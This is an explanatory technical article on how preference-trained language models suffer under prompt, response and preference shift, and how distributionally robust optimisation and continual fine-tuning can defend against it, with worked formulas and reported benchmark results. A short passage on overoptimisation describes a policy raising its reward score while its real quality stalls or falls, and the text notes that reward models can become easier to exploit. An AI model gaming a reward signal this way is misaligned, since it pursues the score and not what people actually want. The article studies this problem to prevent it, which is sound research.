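# Distributionally robust optimisation and continual fine-tuning as defences against distribution shift in preference-trained models

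## Preference training and the shifts it meets

Preference training adjusts a language model using people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Before this stage, the model predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, and it is hard to fully specify what makes an answer good. People can still choose between two answers to the same request, so developers collect many such choices and train the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Much of the manner of today's widely used chat assistants comes from this stage.

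The preference data come from one group of raters, who compared a limited set of responses to a limited set of prompts (the text users send). After release, the prompts and the model's responses change, and users' preferences may differ from the raters'. Statisticians call this mismatch between training data and later use a distribution shift. It can make a preference-trained model behave worse, in ways that depend on what the training fits.

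### From comparisons to a policy

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses. They then sample two responses from the fine-tuned model for each prompt in a collection, and a rater marks the better one. Each comparison produces a record $(x, y^+, y^-)$ of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

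Next comes the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Raters supply choices and not numbers, so the fit needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. Most developers use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

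Two responses with equal scores split the choices evenly. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the choices, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Only the gap counts: adding ten points to every response to a given prompt changes no prediction. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, which amounts to minimising

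$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the comparisons.

The formula uses one reward function for everybody. If 60 of 100 raters prefer response A and 40 prefer B, the best-fitting reward for A is about 0.4 points higher than for B, and a policy trained on that reward favours A for all 100. Xu and colleagues cite this as one reason preference training is fragile.

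In the last step the fine-tuned model becomes the policy: the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, changes the policy so as to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

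Here $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this step. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The divergence is the average, over responses the policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the policy often produces responses that the reference model would almost never produce. For example, if the reference model produces each of two replies half the time and the policy produces the first 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.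 If the first reply in this example scores one point more than the second, the best policy produces it 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 88% at $\beta = 0.5$, and practically always at $\beta = 0.1$.

The penalty exists because the reward model's scores are reliable only near the responses it was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how, as the policy moves away from those responses, the score keeps rising while the quality of the policy's responses, as judged by people, stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

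Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. The penalised problem has a known solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses in a comparison, and since Bradley–Terry uses only the gap it drops out. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

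$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

A DPO policy contains an implicit reward model, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which can fail on unfamiliar data just as a separate reward model can.

### Where the data can change

Whichever loss developers use, they minimise it on samples from one distribution. Xu and colleagues write it as a product. With $c$ for the rater's choice and $\pi_o$ for the model that wrote the responses,

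$$P(x, y_1, y_2, c) = \underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{prompts}}\;\underbrace{\pi_o(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_o(y_2\mid x)}_{\text{responses}}\;\underbrace{P^*(c\mid x, y_1, y_2)}_{\text{labels}}.$$

Prompt shift is a change in $\mu$. For example, a company might collect its comparisons on office work, mostly emails and meeting notes, and then schools adopt the assistant and pupils use it for algebra homework.

Response shift is a change in the responses being judged, and the policy itself usually causes it. For example, raters comparing one-paragraph answers might mildly prefer those with headings, and after several rounds of training the model might write two-page documents unlike any they compared. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that this shift, during training or after release, can leave a reward model's scores miscalibrated or easier to exploit.

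Preference shift is a change in $P^*$. For example, the raters might have preferred thorough replies, while the new customers are delivery drivers who read on their phones and want two lines. Given the same prompt and the same two responses, the drivers would choose the one the raters rejected.

Prompt shift and response shift cause harm because no reward model in practical use can represent human judgement exactly. As Ackermann and colleagues argue for response shift, the best fit is therefore a compromise, and the best compromise on the old responses is generally not the best one on the responses the policy writes now. Even unlimited comparisons of the old kind would not close this gap. Preference shift is worse, because a reward model that captured the old raters' preferences perfectly would still be wrong about the new users.

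Their remedy also shows what the product form is good for. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but weight each one by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_o(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_o(y^-\mid x)},$$

that is, by how much more probable its two responses have become under the current policy. The prompt and label terms are missing from the ratio because they cancel. This costs no new labels, which is its attraction. If the prompts or the preferences have moved as well, the cancellation no longer holds and the weights correct for the wrong thing.

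Rater drift is a change over time in how raters judge the same items, without a matching change in what the model should do. For example, a tired rater may start to pick the longer response without reading to the end. In the records, rater drift looks just like preference shift because both change the labels on familiar kinds of pairs. Developers should follow a change in what users want but not a change only in the raters, and they cannot tell from the new comparisons alone which has happened.

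### Measurements on unfamiliar data

Reward models pick up details of their training sample that are unrelated to response quality. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two human preference datasets. For each comparison, they measured how much more probability the model gave to the rater's choice when that comparison was in the training data than when it was not. In the dataset whose responses came from 21 different language models, the strongest determinant of this difference was which model had written the response. In the other dataset, the reward models did much worse on unseen comparisons from raters with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave. These raters did not differ from the rest in English proficiency or in the topics they raised.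 They may have had different preferences, in which case the second wave was a small preference shift within a single dataset.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) at the data company Scale AI made an early attempt to measure how much distribution shift harms reward models, varying prompts and responses separately. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, they took a reward model trained to judge English summaries and machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the human-preferred summary higher, and calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one summary an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer that summary about 80% of the time. To calculate calibration error, they sorted predictions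 into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a lower error is better.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% |
| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.8% |

Accuracy fell by two points on unfamiliar prompts, while calibration, if anything, improved. On unfamiliar responses, accuracy fell by more than six points and calibration error rose by over a third. LeVine and colleagues then inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, at increasing rates. When the responses were lightly altered, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and confidence fell to match only when they were heavily altered. If real shifts follow this pattern, the reward model would be overconfident during policy training, when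 responses drift away from the familiar a little at a time. It is very uncertain whether they do. The study used one reward model on one task, LeVine and colleagues do not claim that scrambled words resemble any real shift, and machine translation may blur the differences that made one summary better.

Much larger reward models still had the weakness in 2026. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies models that learn from a weaker model's labels, but it also reports reward models trained on the original labels for comparison. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human helpfulness judgements, scored 79.34% on held-out comparisons from the same set and 60.98% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, where guessing scores 50%. Part of the drop occurs because Anthropic's set is harder, since the same base model trained on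 Anthropic's data scores only 72.64% there. The remaining gap of nearly twelve points may slightly overstate the effect of the mismatch between the datasets, because Anthropic's training set is more than six times the size of HelpSteer3's. The average gap was 5.22 points across all the transfers tested, which covered helpfulness and harmlessness in two model families.

These datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labelling procedures. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (word pieces) and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic's. Because these differences occur together, Le and colleagues do not divide the loss in accuracy between prompts, responses and preferences. They also do not report calibration. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that reward models score about 20 points lower on their benchmark of new human prompts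 than on its predecessor, but they also set out to make the new benchmark harder, so the new prompts may not account for the whole drop.

Rewording alone can make reward models much less accurate. On *reWordBench* (2025), which transforms the items of an existing test, accuracy dropped substantially under natural rewordings and often fell below chance under more adversarial ones. DPO's implicit reward seems especially vulnerable. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues trained implicit and separate reward models on the same data with the same loss. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the four hand-written preferred responses all expressed agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model remained perfect, while the implicit one's accuracy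 fell to about 2%, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards.

Razin and colleagues attribute this to how the implicit reward is calculated. It sums the log-probabilities of exact tokens, so training that raises the reward for one way of agreeing can lower it for another wording with the same meaning. The experiment with only eight training responses is an extreme case. When they trained on ordinary chat data, the implicit reward was still less robust than the explicit reward model to paraphrase and translation, but it did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

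Developers can prepare for such shifts with distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over a set of distributions near the training data. They can also respond as shifts occur with continual fine-tuning, in which they repeatedly collect new comparisons and fine-tune the deployed model on them.

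## How a distributionally robust objective works

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of making decisions when the probabilities of outcomes are uncertain. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf, who worked out how much stock a seller should order if they know only the mean and variance of demand. In machine learning, the decision is the choice of a model's parameters, and the uncertain probabilities are those of the data the model will receive after release.

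### The minimax objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the training distribution $P$. For a reward model, each data point $z$ is a comparison and $\ell_\theta(z)$ is its logistic loss, $-\log\sigma$ of the score gap. DRO replaces the single distribution with an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution $Q$ whose distance $D(Q,P)$ from the training distribution is at most a chosen radius $\rho$. It then minimises the worst average loss over that set:

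$$\min_\theta R_\rho(\theta), \qquad R_\rho(\theta) = \max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(z)\big].$$

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies this objective to reward models. Xu and colleagues apply it to DPO, using the DPO loss as $\ell_\theta$. Their ambiguity set can in principle cover prompt, response and preference shifts.

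$R_\rho(\theta)$ is the largest average loss over the distributions in the set, so if the data after release follow one of those distributions, the average loss on them is at most $R_\rho(\theta)$. This bound holds for any model, including one trained in the ordinary way, and robust training only lowers it. The bound does not cover distributions outside the set. It also limits the average loss rather than the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Each wrongly ranked pair has a loss of at least $\log 2$, about 0.69, so a robust loss of 0.30 is compatible with the model ranking up to 43% of pairs wrongly.

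Training alternates between the two halves of the objective. The program computes the loss on each comparison and finds the distribution in the set that makes the average loss highest. Then it takes a gradient step on the average loss under that distribution. Mandal and colleagues do this within each minibatch, the small random sample of data that one training step uses. The worst case within a minibatch only approximates the worst case over the whole dataset, but they prove that for linear reward models the approximation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the batch size.

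### Total variation, chi-squared and KL sets

In a dataset of $n$ comparisons, each starts with weight $p_i = 1/n$. Most ambiguity sets contain other weightings $q_i$ of the same comparisons, and they differ in how they measure the distance between the two:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_i |q_i - p_i|, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_i p_i\Big(\frac{q_i}{p_i}-1\Big)^2, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

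Total variation (TV) is also the largest change in the probability of any event. Pearson's chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in the weights. Mandal and colleagues halve this divergence, so their radius of 0.1 is 0.2 here. The third distance is the KL divergence that preference training uses to keep the policy near the reference model.

All three can represent a change in how common each kind of comparison is, but they treat rare kinds differently. At a radius of 0.1, a topic that makes up half of the prompts can grow to 60% of them under a total variation set, 66% under a chi-squared set and 72% under a KL set. A topic that starts at one prompt in a thousand can reach 10.1% under total variation, 3.7% under KL and only 1.1% under chi-squared. A developer who fears that a rare use will suddenly become common therefore has a reason to prefer total variation.

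The worst case also weights the data differently. Suppose a reward model has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4 on four comparisons. These correspond to probabilities of about 90%, 82%, 74% and 25% for the raters' choices, so the model ranks only the fourth pair wrongly. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.50.

Under total variation, the worst case takes weight from the lowest loss and gives it to the highest. A radius of 0.1 lets 0.1 of the weight move, so the first comparison drops from 0.25 to 0.15 and the fourth rises to 0.35:

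$$0.15(0.1) + 0.25(0.2) + 0.25(0.3) + 0.35(1.4) = 0.63.$$

For chi-squared, it helps to write each new weight as $q_i = p_i(1+u_i)$. The weights must still sum to one, so the $u_i$ average zero, and the radius requires the $u_i^2$ to average at most $\rho$. The average loss then rises by the average of $u_i(\ell_i - \bar\ell)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation $s$ of the losses, and it reaches that value when $u_i$ is proportional to $\ell_i - \bar\ell$. Hence

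$$R_\rho = \bar\ell + \sqrt{\rho}\,s.$$

In the example, the squared deviations from the mean are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.81. They average 0.275, so $s \approx 0.524$, and a radius of 0.1 gives $0.50 + 0.316 \times 0.524 \approx 0.67$. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* that the formula is exact only while no weight is negative, and otherwise overstates the worst case. Here it stays exact up to a radius of about 1.7.

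With a KL set, the worst case multiplies each weight by an exponential of the loss:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

This has the same form as the best policy in preference training, with the loss in place of the reward and the training data in place of the reference model. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour high losses. At $\tau = 1$ the four exponentials are 1.105, 1.221, 1.350 and 4.055, which sum to 7.732. Dividing by the sum gives weights of about 0.14, 0.16, 0.17 and 0.52, and a weighted average loss of about 0.83. The KL divergence of these weights from equal weights is this average minus the logarithm of the mean exponential, or $0.833 - \log 1.933 \approx 0.17$.

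Developers usually start from a radius and need the temperature that goes with it. They can find it from the dual form, which replaces the search over all weightings with a search over one number:

$$R_\rho = \min_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\tau} + \tau\rho\Big\}.$$

At a radius of 0.174, the minimum is at $\tau = 1$, where the two terms, 0.659 and 0.174, add up to the same 0.83. At a radius of 0.1, the minimum is near $\tau = 1.3$ and the robust loss is about 0.75. Developers can also fix the temperature, which is simpler, but then the radius changes during training. As the losses get closer together, the weights become more equal and the model gets less protection.

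| Ambiguity set | Weights on losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.4 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary average) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.1 | 0.19, 0.20, 0.22, 0.39 | 0.67 |
| KL, radius 0.17 | 0.14, 0.16, 0.17, 0.52 | 0.83 |

The fourth comparison gains weight in every row because its loss is high, regardless of why. If the rater clicked the wrong button, robust training in the KL row more than doubles the mistake's influence.

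### Wasserstein sets and known groups

A Wasserstein set contains distributions in which the comparisons themselves have changed. Kuhn and colleagues describe the Wasserstein distance with two piles of sand. The effort of moving a grain is its weight times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance (of order one) is the least total effort needed to turn one pile into the other. In the worst case, comparisons move in whichever directions raise the loss most. If the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance, an average move of $\rho$ raises the average loss by at most $L\rho$. With $L = 2$ and a radius of 0.1, the average loss in the four-comparison example could rise from 0.50 to at most 0.70. Moving only the fourth comparison by 0.4 would use the whole radius, since $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$, and could raise its loss by 0.8 and the average by 0.2.

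Such a set can represent reworded prompts and altered responses, as well as reversed choices if changing the label counts as a finite distance. Text has no natural measure of distance, so developers have to choose one, such as the distance between the vectors that a network computes for two prompts. If "always cite sources" and "never cite sources" have nearly the same vector, the worst case can swap one instruction for the other while keeping the old label, and the model then trains on a mislabelled comparison.

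With a sensible distance, moving data can give more plausible worst cases than reweighting it. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compares the two approaches for uncertain demand. The worst distribution in a set built from a divergence related to KL had gaps in the range of possible demand, while the worst one in the Wasserstein set kept a realistic shape. However, demand is a single number with an obvious distance between values, so the result may not hold for text.

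Developers who know which parts of the data may become more common can build the set from groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, label each training example with its group and allow every mixture of the groups, while the data within each group stay as they are. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so no mixture can be worse than the worst single group. The objective becomes

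$$\min_\theta \max_g \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_g}\big[\ell_\theta(z)\big],$$

with $P_g$ the distribution of group $g$. There is no radius to set. In the four-comparison example, suppose the first and fourth comparisons have school prompts and the other two have office prompts. The group averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so the robust loss is 0.75. Both school comparisons now have weight 0.5, even though the first has the lowest loss of all, and a single mislabelled comparison therefore matters less when its group is large.

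At each step, training multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of that group's current loss and rescales the weights to sum to one. Groups whose loss stays high therefore gain weight gradually, rather than the worst group taking all the weight at once. The training data need group labels, though the model does not need them after release, and the groups have to match the shift that occurs. If developers group the comparisons by topic and the users' language changes instead, the guarantee covers very little of that shift.

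Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, keep a radius but apply it to the group weights. For a moderate chi-squared radius $\rho$, their objective is the ordinary average loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of the loss across groups. This is less pessimistic than optimising for the worst group alone.

### Choosing the radius

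When the radius is zero, the set contains only the training distribution, and DRO becomes ordinary training. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) explains that a large enough Wasserstein set allows all the probability to sit on any single possible case. The model then trains against the worst possible case. A useful radius lies between these extremes and depends on its purpose.

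One purpose is to allow for sampling error. Even if nothing changes after release, the true average loss may be higher than the average on the finite training sample. This error shrinks as the sample grows, so the radius can shrink too. Kuhn and colleagues review results in which a radius proportional to $1/n$ gives nearly the tightest valid bound. The chi-squared formula shows why. With $\rho = 2.7/n$ it becomes $\bar\ell + 1.64\,s/\sqrt{n}$, the usual 95% upper confidence limit for a mean. With 10,000 comparisons and the same spread of losses as in the example, the robust loss exceeds the ordinary average by less than 0.01.

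A radius like this gives almost no protection against a change in users, because collecting more of the old data does not make the new users more like the old ones. Hu and colleagues keep their radius fixed for this reason. The developer then has to choose the radius from an estimate of the shift. Suppose 80% of the training prompts concern office work and 20% schoolwork, and the developer expects an even split next year. If the distribution of prompts within each category stays the same, the radius must be at least 0.30 in total variation, 0.56 in chi-squared or 0.22 in KL for the set to contain the new distribution.

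Published radii can be much smaller. Jin and colleagues use 0.1 for chi-squared and 0.01 for KL, but these apply to reweighting stretches of text within the model's responses, not to a mix of prompts. In this mix, the same radii would let the share of schoolwork rise from 20% to only 33% (chi-squared) or 26% (KL). A developer who copied them would be guarding against a much milder shift than the one expected.

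Shift is easiest to estimate for prompts, since developers can compare the prompts in their logs with those in the training set without paying for labels. A preference shift is harder to estimate because detecting it requires new judgements. Hu and colleagues suggest a more practical approach: estimate both the average loss and its spread across groups on held-out data, and raise the radius for as long as the fall in the spread seems worth the rise in the average. This measures how much average loss rises with added protection, but not how much protection the model will need. A developer who judged radii by average held-out loss alone would usually choose one at or near zero.

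### Limits of reweighting

Reweighting cannot add cases that are missing from the training data. A distribution that gives positive probability to something with zero probability in training has infinite KL and chi-squared divergence from the training distribution, so no finite radius brings it into the set. If no rater saw a school prompt, for example, no weighting of the comparisons creates one. Reweighting also cannot create a preference that no rater expressed. If 60 of 100 raters chose response A and 40 chose B, reweighting can make B the majority choice, but if all 100 chose A, A wins under every weighting.

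A total variation set could include cases absent from the data, since moving a tenth of the probability onto a new case adds only 0.1 to the distance. But the loss on a comparison has no upper limit, so the worst-case loss over all conceivable comparisons would usually be infinite at any radius above zero. Kuhn and colleagues note that most work restricts the set to cases already in the data. Wasserstein sets do include new cases, but only those close to the old ones under the chosen distance.

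#### When the model fits every example

A different problem arises in large networks, which can fit nearly every training example. Once every loss is close to zero, so is every weighted average of the losses, and the ordinary model is already close to optimal for the robust objective. Sagawa and colleagues observed this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. With standard settings, ordinary and group-robust training both reached nearly perfect training accuracy on every group, and both scored 41.1% on their worst group in testing. On a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the worst-group scores were 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with robust training. Robust training helped more on a third dataset, of birds against misleading backgrounds, raising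 the worst-group score from 60.0% to 76.9%.

They then stopped the networks from fitting the data perfectly, either by penalising large parameters much more heavily or by ending training early. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group.

| Task | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Hair colour | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
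| Birds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Birds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Sentence pairs | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularisation alone worsened performance on the worst group in both image tasks. A model that cannot fit all the data must make errors somewhere, and ordinary training leaves them in the rare group. Robust training shifts errors away from that group, but lowers average accuracy by between one and three points under early stopping. The right kind of regularisation varied by task, and the stronger penalty did not help on the language task.

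Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain mathematically why the weights stop mattering. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss.) They consider a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained with squared loss. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters, so the parameters can move only in directions that combine those inputs, whatever the weights are and however they change. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable set of parameters fits every example. The weights affect how the parameters get there, but training ends at the same values. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, ordinary training, fixed weights and group-robust training all converged to the same parameters.

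Reward models use the logistic loss, which no finite parameters can bring to zero, so in a linear model the parameters keep growing. Zhai and colleagues show that their direction still converges to the same solution, provided the weights on the training examples settle at positive values. They prove a similar result for extremely wide neural networks with squared loss. They also show that a penalty changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to keep the training loss noticeably above zero, which agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' measurements.

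How far this applies to preference training depends on whether the model fits every comparison. The theory assumes linear or extremely wide models and very long training. Developers typically fine-tune language models for a small fixed number of passes through the data, which is already a form of early stopping. Raters who disagree about the same pair also keep the loss above zero, because no score can match both judgements. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses at every step, so there is no fixed set of responses to fit. Jin and colleagues reweight the losses in this setting and report gains on most of their mathematics benchmarks.

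Zhai and colleagues doubt that early stopping is enough, because in two large comparisons from 2021 robust methods did not significantly beat ordinary training on realistic shifts, even with early stopping. They are more hopeful about better pretraining, more data, or a loss with a heavier tail. Such a loss makes the final solution of a linear classifier depend on the weights again. Developers can check for the problem by looking at the worst-case training loss. If it is nearly zero, the weights probably no longer have much effect.

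#### When the robust answer is the ordinary one

Hu and colleagues found that robust training can also change nothing when the model does not fit the data perfectly. They consider sets that allow every example to be reweighted freely, and they measure performance by the error rate. Under total variation with a radius of 0.1, the worst case moves 0.1 of the weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. A model with a 25% error rate then has a worst-case error of 35%, and one with a 20% error rate has a worst-case error of 30%, so their ranking stays the same. Hu and colleagues prove that worst-case error ranks models in the same order as ordinary error for the whole family of divergences that includes chi-squared and KL, except where the worst-case error reaches 100%.

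Training uses a smooth loss instead of the error rate, but this does not fix the method. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, robust training with the usual classification losses still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. With limited data and a limited model, a robust solution for binary classification is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which punishes large errors more and makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

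Their remedy is to reweight groups instead of single examples, since the proofs no longer hold when examples in a group must share a weight. They tested linear classifiers on Adult, a census dataset, against changes in how common each class was. Ordinary training had an error rate of 15.3% and a worst-case error of 30.4%. Robust training with a separate weight for each example did almost the same, at 15.4% and 30.4%. The group version raised the ordinary error to 18.7% but cut the worst-case error to 19.1%. Results varied across the eight datasets, and on one, a set of satellite images, the group version did no better than ordinary training.

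The result is less damaging for preference-trained models, because policy training uses the size of the reward gap as well as its sign. Suppose the only data are the earlier 60–40 split between A and B, which gives A a reward lead of about 0.4 under ordinary training. With a total variation radius of 0.05, A's share of the choices can range from 55% to 65%. The robust fit uses 55%, which halves the lead to 0.20. If the reference model produces both responses equally often and $\beta = 0.5$, the policy then produces A 60% of the time instead of 69%. At a radius of 0.1 or more, the lead disappears and the policy keeps the reference model's even split. No radius makes the fitted model favour B, even if most of the new users prefer B.

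## Robust training against shifts in prompts

Mandal and colleagues presented a method at ICML 2026 that aims to protect models against prompt shift while changing ordinary preference training as little as possible. It uses a total variation set and the same reweighting step for the reward model, the policy and DPO.

### Reweighting each minibatch

To train the reward model, the program draws a minibatch of $n$ comparisons, finds the worst-case weights within the radius, and takes a gradient step with them:

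$$q^* = \arg\max_{q:\;\frac12\sum_i|q_i-1/n|\,\le\,\rho}\;\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell_\theta(z_i), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^*\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_\theta(z_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A standard optimisation package solves for the weights, and the rest of the training code stays as it was.

Suppose the program computes the weights over 16 comparisons, the number each processor handled at a time in the experiments. Each starts with a weight of 0.0625. At a radius of 0.2, the three comparisons with the lowest losses lose all their weight, the next lowest loses 20% of its weight, and the weight of the comparison with the highest loss rises to 0.26. At 0.4, six comparisons have no weight and the highest-loss comparison has a weight of 0.46. At 1.0, the highest-loss comparison has all the weight, so the other 15 have no effect on the step.

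The loss is highest on the pair where the model scores the response the rater rejected furthest above the one the rater preferred. This can happen because the prompt is of a rare kind or because the rater made a mistake. The reward models in these experiments matched about 76% of the labels on held-out data, so a batch of 16 contains about four pairs that the model ranks differently from the rater. A large radius puts most of the weight on one of them.

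For linear reward models, Mandal and colleagues prove that getting within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible robust loss takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, each on a batch of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about four times as many steps, each on a batch about four times as large.

#### Policy training and DPO

In policy training, the program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes a response $y_i$ to each. The worst case now moves weight towards the prompts with the lowest penalised reward:

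$$q^* = \arg\min_{q}\;\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\left(r(x_i,y_i) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}\right),$$

with the same limit on $q$ as before. This step compares rewards across prompts, but Bradley–Terry leaves the overall level of reward for each prompt undetermined. If the reward model happened to score every reply to a greeting ten points higher, mathematics prompts would gain weight at the expense of greetings, even if the policy already answered the mathematics prompts as well as it could. A single network probably gives similar offsets to similar prompts, but nothing in the fit requires it to.

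The theory for this stage assumes natural policy gradient, a method that adjusts each step for how strongly it changes the policy's probabilities. Mandal and colleagues instead used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice for language models, in their experiments. PPO estimates an advantage for each token, which measures how much better the outcome was than a separate value network had predicted. It makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting the size of each change.

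Mandal and colleagues tried applying the weights to the rewards and advantages, and separately to the policy loss. They adopted the first version because it scored slightly better, but they compared the two on the same benchmarks they use to evaluate the method. Each robust PPO run used a reward model trained at the same radius, so the results do not show how much each stage contributes.

Robust DPO uses the reward-model procedure but replaces the logistic loss on scores with the DPO loss. The DPO loss depends only on the difference in implicit reward between two responses to the same prompt, so it avoids comparing rewards across prompts.

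### Results for reward models

In their main experiments, Mandal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, which combines several public preference datasets. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs in four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard (where the worse response is difficult to spot), Safety and Reasoning. They averaged five training runs at each radius, whereas an earlier version of the paper reported one run per radius. The appendix adds results for Mistral-7B, a larger model. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy for selected radii, next to the weight that the worst of 16 comparisons would receive.

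| Radius | Weight of the worst comparison | Gemma-2B, mean of five runs | Gemma-2B, one run | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 0.06 | 72.3% | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 72.9% | 73.3% | 78.8% |
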